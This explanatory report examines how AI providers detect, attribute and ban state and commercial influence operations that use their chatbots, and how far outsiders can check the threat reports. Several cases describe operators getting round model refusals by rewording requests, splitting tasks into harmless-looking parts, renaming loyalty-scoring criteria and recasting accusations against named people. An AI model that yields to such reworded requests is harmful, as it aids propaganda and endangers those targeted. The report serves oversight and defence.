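A provider finds most operations in its own records of what users typed, then searches the open internet for the resulting material. Anthropic says its detection systems found two of the nine operations in its September 2026 report, continuing investigations found five, and outside tips led to the other two. The provider then judges who is responsible, closes the accounts, writes new detection rules and shares what it has learned.

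### Refusals and automated flags

An operator's first obstacle is the model's refusals, which work best when the harm is plain. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas in bulk from a China-based user who was recruiting informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. But a refusal stops only the request as worded. When Claude refused to write a dossier because it looked like political defamation, the Turkish firm working on Malaysia negotiated milder language and carried on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who got around refusals by asking for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere.

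Providers also run classifiers, programs that score activity for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic says its systems can detect signals from planning a campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material. The company warns some users before it bans them. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on how much suspect activity builds up across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

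Much of an operator's work looks ordinary. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that may be innocent or part of an operation depending on the context. The company therefore gives more weight to patterns of behaviour than to single prompts. One tweet praising a Kenyan minister over electricity prices is weak evidence of an operation, but the Kenyan marketer whom Anthropic banned had asked, in several sessions, for batches of exactly fifty tweets, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public comment.

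Classifiers also flag mostly innocent users, because operators are so rare. If 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to operators, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 operators and about 10,000 innocent users. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result, so a provider needs people to check the accounts that the software flags.

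### Accounts, payments and investigators

Investigators can also use account data, such as a customer's email address, phone number, payment details, location and regular hours of use. In one 2025 OpenAI case, someone had reportedly used a ChatGPT account's email address to send phishing messages. OpenAI also banned users who wrote as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy but typed in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, mostly during mainland working hours.

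Operators disguise some of these details. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get past its region block, but they then repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and jobs, and some of their documents carried official branding in the footer. Identity checks would make disguise harder. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing them for a few uses of Claude, partly to enforce its usage policy, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

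### What a provider sees, and where its sight ends

A social media company sees the finished posts and the people who respond, whereas a provider may see the plan, the drafts and the paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark", which had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Searching only for propaganda would have missed most of this activity. The reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably ran the centre rather than merely observing it (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks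 to influence Western media*, 2026).

Such documents can also be misleading. OpenAI found that the Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the sales pitches.

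Once a user copies text out of the chat window, investigators can follow it only by searching for the same words in public. In the Rybar case, they found four Telegram posts by four accounts, with two of the posts quoting the other two. All four matched comments that one ChatGPT account had generated, so the apparent exchange had a single source. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts, which sometimes posted material that its models had not written.

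If an operator generated the content with another model, investigators have to look for other details. The Chinese user's status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi listed a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, on accounts created around then. In November, a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions. None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The match makes it likely that the report described a real campaign, but it does not prove who controlled each account.

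A mismatch between a model's output and what an operation publishes can show how the operation works. OpenAI banned a Russian operation called "Stop News" that had ChatGPT write video scripts, translate them into French and draft prompts for another company's video generator. One finished video had a caption with a grammatical mistake that ChatGPT's translation did not have. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had checked it. OpenAI could not tell which company's model had made the video.

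### Attribution, bans and shared evidence

Providers combine these clues to judge who is behind an operation, and their confidence in the result varies. Anthropic attributed the "Deadshot" network to Emirati officials with high confidence, but had only low confidence that the user targeting Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI traced Dark Clark to Russia without naming an agency. In the same report, it said that a commercial firm it could not identify was probably behind an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines.

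The ban is the simplest step. The provider closes the accounts and, if it has identified a firm, may bar the whole organisation. Anthropic also turns the habits it has observed into detection rules, as it did after banning the Bangladeshi activist, whom it expected to open new accounts.

Providers then share "indicators", details that others can search for, such as web addresses, social media handles and server addresses. One indicator in the case of the French advertising agency was a web hosting identifier that tied its fake news sites to a single account. Another company could use it to find the whole network without seeing any prompts.

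Sharing findings helps because operators use several companies' products. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI told it about someone who had been banned from ChatGPT and returned. OpenAI used a 2025 Anthropic report to link one of Anthropic's cases to an operator that OpenAI had banned the year before. Both companies also pass some findings to governments, as OpenAI did in both of its October 2026 cases.

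### From an invoice to a ban: Radio Lengo Songo

Anthropic learned of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. The group had obtained two invoices, from April and May 2026, for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude at a little over €20 a month each. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes how the group traced the invoices. The billing address was a tourist apartment building in central Madrid. Two email addresses on the invoices led to a man whom the group identified as the local coordinator of Politology, formerly the Wagner Group's influence branch. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of Politology after Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023. One invoice was in the name of a former employee of the French embassy in the capital, Bangui, whom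 media linked to Politology had smeared.

The researchers sent their evidence to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI connected it to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. The users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews and done research using public sources. Anthropic was still investigating when the researchers published their findings in July.

Anthropic's account, published in September, describes a much wider use of Claude. A Russian speaker in Bangui ran daily production for Radio Lengo Songo, in coordination with RT, Sputnik Afrique and the Russian state news agency TASS. The user supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts. The user also told Claude to remove formatting habits that might reveal that the text was AI-generated. The operators offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign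 journalists in return for airtime on the national broadcaster.

Claude also did personnel work, drafting contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", a system for scoring their articles, and recommendations on whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and went on using them. The user also kept updated files on opposition politicians and produced forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie, the military police.

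Claude refused outright when the user asked for material naming real people as militants, which was meant to provoke security forces to act against them. The user then recast the material as claims from anonymous sources. The danger was real, given the station's history. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), in May 2024 the station published a photograph of a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation under a headline announcing the arrest of an American spy. The article set off a wave of similar accusations in the regional media.

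Anthropic concluded that the user was Politology's local media coordinator. It did not name the person, but its description fits the man the researchers had traced. It placed the operation in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the content daily, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic then removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detections based on the operation's behaviour.

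All Eyes on Wagner argues that tasks such as summarising news or translating articles would not immediately trigger a provider's safeguards. That may explain why the ChatGPT accounts escaped notice, but it explains less well why the Claude account did, because that account had been used for forgery and for a request that Claude refused. Anthropic says the researchers' tip started its review, and does not explain why those requests had not started one earlier.

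The subscriptions cost almost nothing compared with the operation's budget. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*, based on leaked Politology documents, reports that nearly $100,000 was set aside in May 2024, partly to fund the station.

### Privacy, wrongful bans and appeals

All of this depends on a provider keeping users' conversations and being willing to read them. Those conversations may also contain other people's words. The Iranian exile group analysed about 52,000 archived messages from its conversations with the impersonated activist's contacts. The contacts had never accepted Anthropic's terms, yet Anthropic's investigators could examine their messages.

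Governments can also ask for such records. Anthropic says US agencies may ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and may use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request the contents of conversations in national security cases. For 2024 it reported 0 to 99 national security demands, covering 0 to 99 accounts. Its transparency page does not list how many conversations its own staff have read.

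No provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for influence operations, the share of innocent users it wrongly identifies as operators. The closest figures are Anthropic's totals for bans of every kind, which were 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and have since risen steeply.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
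| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but the rate of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, because many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal and Anthropic may reverse a ban for reasons other than a mistake. The totals also combine breaches of the usage policy with other violations, such as opening an account in an unsupported country, so they don't measure how often Anthropic mistakes a campaigner for a propagandist.

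Activists are especially exposed to that mistake. A dissident writing about Iran may use a VPN, a foreign phone number and a pseudonym, translate the same message into several languages, and ask for dozens of posts at a time, all for honest reasons. An operator does much the same, and the deception that distinguishes the two often happens outside the chat. Two of Anthropic's nine cases, the Iranian exiles and the Awami League supporter, involved opponents of a government in power. Both cases included clear evidence of deception, including an impersonated activist and a program named "fake_news_3.py", but a more careful group would be harder to classify.

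A banned Claude user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and a member of a suspended organisation can request a review. Appeals go to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems and enforces the policy. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal. No AI Lockout, a campaign group, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", and wants every appeal to bring a real review and a real reason. Banned users can still export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they receive depending on the violation.

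## What have the threat reports found, and can anyone check them?

Most public evidence about influence operations that use generative AI comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI and Anthropic have found that most of these operations reach few real people, although material from several appeared in established news outlets and one drew a reaction from a member of the European Parliament. Google caught propagandists using its chatbot but could not find their output online. Journalists, researchers and a French government agency have confirmed parts of some cases, and in one case outside research led OpenAI to lower its estimate. But outsiders cannot read the conversations behind the reports, and they do not know which cases the companies left out.

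### Three series of reports

The longest series began in May 2024 with OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. It covered five operations that had used the company's models for tasks such as writing comments, inventing names and biographies for social media accounts, translating text and fixing simple code. None of the five scored above Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In October 2024, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* counted more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" since January, but these included hackers as well as propagandists. OpenAI has published reports every few months since then, and those of June, August and October 2026 dealt only with influence operations.

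Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described one commercial influence network. Two more reports followed that year. The fourth, in September 2026, described nine influence cases alongside hacking, fraud, surveillance and other misuse.

Google covers propaganda only briefly, in a series mostly about hacking. The May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), followed one in February.

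| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report covering influence operations | May 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 |
| Reports since | At least nine in all by October 2026 | Four in all by September 2026 | Several, including February and May 2026 |
| Influence operations described | At least 18 | At least ten | No count |
| Where the operators came from | Mainly Russia, China and Iran | Russia, Iran, Turkey, France, the UAE, Bangladesh and Kenya, plus an Iranian exile group | Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia |
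| Measure of reach | Breakout Scale | Breakout Scale, except for Russian state media | None |
| Details that others can search for | Some web addresses, hashtags and screenshots of posts | Web and server addresses, account names, archived pages | None for influence operations |

Microsoft and Meta also publish findings on influence operations. Meta mostly describes networks it has removed from Facebook and Instagram, whatever tools their operators used, while Microsoft's analysts mainly follow state-backed groups across the internet. These findings can corroborate an AI provider's case, but they don't provide comparable counts of AI misuse.

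Google Threat Intelligence Group found that people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia had used AI to produce political satire and other persuasive material, some of it for printed posters. Operators used Gemini to research, write and translate, and became better at building tools for their work. But the group did not find the generated content in circulation, and it concluded that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough for an influence campaign.

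That conclusion is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because an operator can edit a text until no search will match it, post it in a private group or print it on a poster. Google also monitors propaganda on the open internet. It found that a pro-Russian campaign called "Operation Overload" had taken a real news video and added a false montage, narrated by what was probably an AI copy of the journalist's voice. Google did not say whose software had made the voice. It had therefore not traced the video to any request, just as it could not match the requests it had seen to published propaganda. OpenAI and Anthropic have often matched requests to published propaganda. Anthropic, for example, found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account identical to text Claude had written.

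### Seven operations, rated from 1 to 5

OpenAI has given its influence cases ratings from 1 to 5 on the Breakout Scale. The seven below show the range.

| Operation | How it tried to reach people | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Cartoons and comments from fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments and images from fake Americans | Probably 2 |
| Stop News | Fake news sites and short videos | 2, lowered from 3 |
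| International Burke Institute | A fake think tank and posts promoting it | Low 3 |
| No Bell | Articles by an invented academic in African news outlets | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles by invented journalists in real outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | A fake research centre, forged recordings and hoaxes | 5 |

The Category 2 rating for "Data Center Bandwagon" is inferred from two sources. OpenAI's June 2026 report rates "Tech and Tariffs", a second Chinese campaign, as Category 1, and CyberScoop reported that the two campaigns had received a 1 and a 2.

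Most operations get low ratings. The operators of one that OpenAI called "High Five" wanted to flood the comment sections of Facebook pages. OpenAI found that none of the comments it identified got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most got none. It also found little authentic engagement with "Uncle Spam", an operation that posted polarising material on American politics. OpenAI rated both operations Category 2.

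"No Bell" was the operation behind Dr Manuel Godsin, the supposed Norwegian-trained academic. "Bogus Bylines" used the same method on a larger scale. Its Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. The operation placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk.

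The "Dark Clark" operators used a wider range of tactics. Their Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its supposed head, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. Johnson describes several of their fakes, most of them meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. One fake recording had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, had a state water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the Bolivian government denied. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted.

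Dark Clark was rated 5 because of a chain of events that began in Peru. According to Huo, the operators reported impersonating a regional education authority and tricking some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, whose Ukrainian nationalist movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

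Public sources support the later links in that chain, but Huo cites the operators' internal reports for the first, that Russians caused the school event. The operators' claim to have impersonated an education office is more specific than a general boast, and OpenAI evidently believed it. Still, the highest rating OpenAI has given depends partly on the word of operators who exaggerated elsewhere. The rating is also weak evidence of how many people saw the hoax, since one politician's response is enough to reach Category 5.

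Johnson describes the October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. That is true of the Category 5 case, but OpenAI had already placed two operations, including No Bell, at the low end of Category 4 in February.

### Do planted articles travel further than fake accounts?

In October 2026 OpenAI compared the campaigns its banned users had described. According to Huo, it found that campaigns planting false stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those using fake social media accounts. The ratings in the table fit that finding. Operations built on fake accounts scored 1 or 2, while those that got into real outlets scored 4 or 5.

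Part of the contrast comes from the scale. An operation can be rated 4 for an article that almost nobody reads, as long as a mainstream outlet carried it, while an operation whose social media posts get many views can stay at 2. "Stop News", a Russian operation that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised France, had a YouTube channel with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) still rated it Category 2, because nobody seemed to have shared the videos or cited them in the media. That rating is correct under the scale, but the ratings alone cannot show which method reaches more people.

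Bogus Bylines allows a fairer comparison because the same operators planted articles and generated comments. Their batches of comments, in English and Persian, attracted few views, likes or replies. Some of the outlets that ran their articles had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But followers are only potential readers, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The comparison favours planted articles, but nobody has measured by how much.

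Getting into a real outlet can also mean different things. The Middle East Monitor, a British-based site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News. The American site Daily Kos hosted another of the personas, but only in a community section where anyone may post without prior review by staff. Huo reported both cases together, although only the Middle East Monitor seems to have made an editorial decision to publish the articles.

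AI may have made a difference for the articles that editors did accept. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that ChatGPT had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A similar operation would have struggled to do that a few years earlier, he said. If he is right, losing ChatGPT would have hurt them more than it hurt the Russians behind Dark Clark, whose local staff wrote most of the research centre's material themselves.

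The Russian state-media contributors whom Anthropic banned had no outside editors to win over, because they already supplied the outlets. Anthropic described the work behind their four accounts:

- A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. This user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.
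- A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and supplied a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent local commentary.
- An employee of a state-owned outlet produced on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, working from newswires and from statements by Russia's defence ministry and foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic matched some of this output to material that appeared publicly. One Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and in at least one confirmed instance Claude's material was broadcast. But Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, and it gave the case no Breakout rating. A rating would have been hard to interpret, because a broadcaster starts with a mass audience.

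### How far the ratings are comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same scale but apply its lower steps differently, so their ratings there are not directly comparable. OpenAI gave "High Five" a 2 because it operated on several platforms with little sign that real people picked up its content. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, though Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond those channels. By OpenAI's reasoning, that operation would also be a 2.

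Anthropic's own ratings are not entirely consistent either. It put the Emirati network in Category 3 for running on several social media platforms, but it put the Iranian exile group in Category 2, even though that group used several platforms as well as television and radio. Nimmo's Category 3 requires a message to spread among several communities on several platforms, so using several platforms is not enough. Readers can therefore learn very little from the difference between a 2 and a 3, especially across companies. The step to 4 is more dependable, because anyone can look for an article in a news outlet.

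### Which cases the public gets to see

A provider's report contains the cases it found, investigated and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Neither company says how many influence operations it investigated in total, how many cases it closed without publishing or how often its suspicions proved wrong. Without these figures, nobody can calculate what share of operations fail or whether their number is rising.

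The apparent rise in OpenAI's ratings is hard to interpret because the published cases fit several explanations. In May 2024 no operation scored above 2, and by October 2026 one had scored 5. Operators may have become more effective. OpenAI may also have become better at tracing them, particularly when operators described offline hoaxes in their progress reports. It may also have started to publish the more dramatic cases separately, as in October 2026, when its report contained only two operations, both with high ratings.

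Low ratings have a similar problem. Anthropic argues that it often catches an operation before it can build an audience, which would make little reach a sign that enforcement works. That may be true in some cases, but the French agency LKM Company is a doubtful example. Its fake news sites went up in mid-2025, so it had some months to find readers before the period covered by Anthropic's report began that December, yet most of its articles drew little response. Its failure may have had more to do with the sites than with the ban.

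The operators who appear in the threat reports may also be unusually careless. The Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked, and Linvill thought the Russians' use of ChatGPT to save effort on their own reports had "helped get them caught". An operator who used a model only for short, harmless-looking translations and never mentioned an employer would be much less likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases probably make operators look less competent than they are on average.

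### When the evidence is a boast

Many of the most striking details in the threat reports come from operators' own documents, which are more reliable on some subjects than others. The Dark Clark memos were good evidence of who ran the research centre, because a manager has little reason to invent a payroll, but poor evidence of impact. OpenAI therefore looked for public traces of a campaign before accepting that it had worked.

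Searching the internet can expose an operator's false claim of success only if success would have left a trace online. OpenAI could check whether a school event or a government denial had happened, but a search could not verify an operator's claim to have persuaded a local official over dinner. Providers can discount such claims, but readers see only the claims that providers choose to repeat.

### OpenAI reports on campaigns against OpenAI

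In June 2026 OpenAI published findings in which it had a direct stake. One operation, Data Center Bandwagon, attacked the construction of AI data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends. The operators of another, Tech and Tariffs, criticised American technology policy, and OpenAI linked them to a network accusing ChatGPT of leaking its users' data. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was raising money for data centres and "is not a neutral party".

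The evidence for the first campaign is fairly strong. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, through VPNs, and asked for comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. They requested comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, and investigators found the resulting text and images on X. The users also uploaded a work report about building believable Facebook accounts, keeping backups and avoiding detection. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) concluded that the users were a cluster probably based in China.

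The message may have been true. The operators used reporting from a legitimate regional newspaper to argue that demand from data centres was raising household electricity bills, and their accounts linked to real news stories. OpenAI acknowledged existing public concerns about data centres and did not claim that foreigners had created the opposition. It found no evidence that the posts had spread beyond the operation. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told CyberScoop that the operators were jumping onto a genuine domestic debate.

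OpenAI's framing was less restrained than its findings. It described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and spoke of resisting "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It thus used a campaign that influenced almost nobody to associate criticism of data centres with Beijing. Someone who reads only the title, with its claim that Chinese operations "are targeting AI debates in the US", could easily conclude that local opponents are repeating foreign propaganda.

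The second case depends more on trust. OpenAI found accounts on X whose owners claimed that a leak of their ChatGPT data had harmed them. None of them appeared to have posted text written by its models, so the company had no private records tying them to the banned users. It relied on public behaviour instead:

- These accounts repeatedly interacted with and amplified the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and reposted one of their ChatGPT-written posts.
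- On one occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other.
- All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them without OpenAI's involvement.

This is reasonable evidence that the accounts belonged together, and OpenAI claimed only that they were "likely" part of one network. An outsider could in principle repeat the analysis, although the suspensions make that harder. OpenAI also said the allegations of a data leak were "entirely false", but it offered no supporting evidence in the report, and it is both the accused party and the holder of the records that would settle the matter.

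The motive OpenAI suggested has a precedent. In 2022 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the security firm Mandiant reported that a Chinese network had used fake accounts to attack the Australian mining company Lynas over a planned rare earths plant in Texas. The network later targeted two North American competitors. This makes a campaign against an American AI company plausible, but does not show that this one was part of a state plan. OpenAI admitted it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

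The reports also contain findings that reflect badly on the companies that published them, which makes the reports more believable. OpenAI disclosed that its models had given one of the Chinese users general advice on storing and managing data for a system to monitor online opinion, but the models did not explain how to collect the data. Anthropic described Claude helping to draft disguised political testimony and to rank employees by loyalty. A company interested only in advertising itself would have left these details out, though publishing them also promotes the company by showing that it caught the misuse.

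### What outsiders have confirmed

Parts of a threat report differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The posts, articles or websites exist | Yes, if the provider gives addresses or names and nobody has deleted them |
| They reached few people | Roughly, from views, shares and press coverage |
| The same people run several accounts or sites | Partly, from shared hosting, timing and repeated text |
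| A particular firm or government is responsible | Sometimes, if other records point the same way |
| A particular company's model wrote the text | Rarely, without the provider's records |
| The published cases are typical | No |

Outside researchers led OpenAI to change its finding on the Stop News operation. In October 2024 OpenAI rated the operation Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. Researchers at VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, and independent investigators later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the sites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI published the correction in October 2025 and lowered the rating to Category 2.

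The correction reflects well on OpenAI, which drew attention to its own mistake. The company had counted apparent partnerships as evidence of the operation's reach, and it took people looking into the supposed partners to discover that the partnerships were fake. The reach of other operations could be overstated in the same way if no outsider has looked at them closely. Outsiders could check this case because OpenAI had named the operation's websites and described its methods.

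The Burke Institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had ever heard of the institute, according to the Council's article *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. This establishes, independently of ChatGPT's records, that the roster was false. The article's author formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, so she knows the field well, but she relied on OpenAI for the link to Russia.

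Journalists did something similar with Bogus Bylines. OpenAI did not name the publications that had carried the fake journalists' work, but NBC News counted the articles in the Middle East Monitor. Huo found posts by one persona on Daily Kos and asked both sites for comment. The Middle East Monitor did not reply but has taken down the author pages. The reporters thus confirmed that the bylines had been published, and they named the sites so that readers could judge what kind of outlets they were.

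Some evidence about Dark Clark predates OpenAI's report. In March 2026, the fact-checking organisation Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The Bolivian government's denial was also public. These sources show that the falsehoods circulated, but only OpenAI's records tie them to Russian users of ChatGPT. The independent evidence is stronger in the Central African case, because outside researchers had invoices and had identified a suspect before Anthropic published anything.

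Anthropic makes further checks easier by releasing details of some networks. For the French agency, it published a sample of the fake outlets and their matching X accounts, and made the full list available separately. Anyone can check whether the sites share a design, a launch date and near-identical articles. On 11 September 2025, for example, several of them published almost the same story about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. That supports the claim of a single network, but it doesn't show that Claude wrote the stories or that LKM Company ordered them.

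The companies' cautious wording also helps readers separate what a provider observed from what it inferred, though it does not give them access to the observations themselves. When OpenAI found a cartoon about the Philippine president on both the Tech and Tariffs network and an earlier Chinese operation, it said this was not enough to link the two conclusively.

The closest substitute for inspection is a competitor's own investigation. After OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer, two companies had examined separate sets of private conversations. But they have similar commercial interests and exchange leads, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. Neither company describes opening the underlying conversations to an independent reviewer. Users' privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but it would not prevent a vetted researcher from examining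 a sample under confidentiality, including cases the company had decided not to publish.

Outside critics also question how much the findings matter even when accurate. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Access to a provider's logs would not settle that question.

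## What happens to an operation after it is refused or banned?

After a refusal or ban, an operation can stop, pause, or continue with another account, provider or model. The provider may also expose it in a threat report. The public record contains several clear cases of operations moving elsewhere and one good measurement of a pause, but it is hard to find a confirmed case of an operation that ended for good because a provider cut it off. In threat reports, "disrupted" usually means that the provider closed the operation's accounts, and the public seldom learns what the operators did next.

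### After a refusal

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi is the best-documented case. In mid-October 2025, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help refine a six-part plan. The operators would attack her in comments, accuse her of far-right leanings, and send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. They would also stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs, and spread cheerful comments about Inner Mongolia.

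ChatGPT refused, and the user went quiet. OpenAI later found that accounts had posted campaign material by 27 October. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the plan's six parts, omitting only Inner Mongolia. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. It also withheld very little help, because the user had already written the plan and only wanted it improved.

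The campaign still failed to find an audience, probably more because social media companies had quickly removed so many of its accounts than because of ChatGPT's refusal. The operators uploaded one video to YouTube three times between 27 October and 18 November, changing the title or hashtag, and none of the copies had more than four views by the end of November.

In the Malaysian case, Claude objected to the defamatory dossier and to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the Turkish operator softened the wording and kept building the same system. Much of that system was software for running fake accounts, and the change in wording did not affect how it worked. The operator also ran a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", which republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media as independent Malaysian reporting.

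Refusing a single request may still protect someone. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether the new version named anyone. If it did not, the refusal may have kept the security forces from pursuing those people, even though the operation continued.

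### After a ban

The clearest evidence that a ban can interrupt an operation comes from a network that praised the government of Azerbaijan on X and Facebook. OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) describes how its operators, who possibly worked for a commercial firm, used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake people, analyse other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI cut them off in early June 2024. The roughly 150 accounts it had identified then stopped posting, and did not resume during that summer's elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Some began posting again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-written, but they had not come from OpenAI's models.

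OpenAI attributes the pause to the operators' use of its models at so many stages that one ban disrupted several of them at once. Without AI, an operation of that size would probably have needed a large team of trolls. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it had also shared information with other companies, which may have put pressure on the accounts. A commercial network can also fall silent because a client has stopped paying. The pause probably made little difference to voters, since the most popular X account that OpenAI found in the network had 222 followers.

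The people behind A2Z also found another provider. In October 2025, OpenAI linked them to the influence-for-hire network that Anthropic had exposed in March 2025. That network used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The people behind A2Z had therefore started using Claude within about nine months of losing OpenAI's models, unless they had been using both all along. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed reporting had made the connection possible.

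The Russian operation "Stop News" returned to OpenAI's services after the company banned it. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and a year later reported banning a new set of its accounts. The operators kept their main brand, "Newstop Africa", but changed their methods. The French agency VIGINUM found that they used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on them. They used ChatGPT mostly for text, including scripts for short videos, and used other companies' tools to produce an AI newsreader that was praising Russia on TikTok by January 2025.

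The drop in images is one of the few visible effects of exposure on how an operation works, though the operators may simply have come to prefer video. OpenAI thought a marketing company was running the operation, since the same accounts wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites. Income from that work could probably sustain the company even when its propaganda did poorly. Newstop Africa's X account had only 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

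The Kenyan marketer had already returned to ChatGPT after a ban when OpenAI alerted Anthropic. Switching providers took almost no effort because any fluent model could do the work. The marketer decided on the message before opening Claude, and often pasted in 50 topics and draft tweets for the model to make more human. Anthropic's ban depended on OpenAI's tip, since a provider that gets no warning from its competitors will see an operator banned elsewhere as a new customer.

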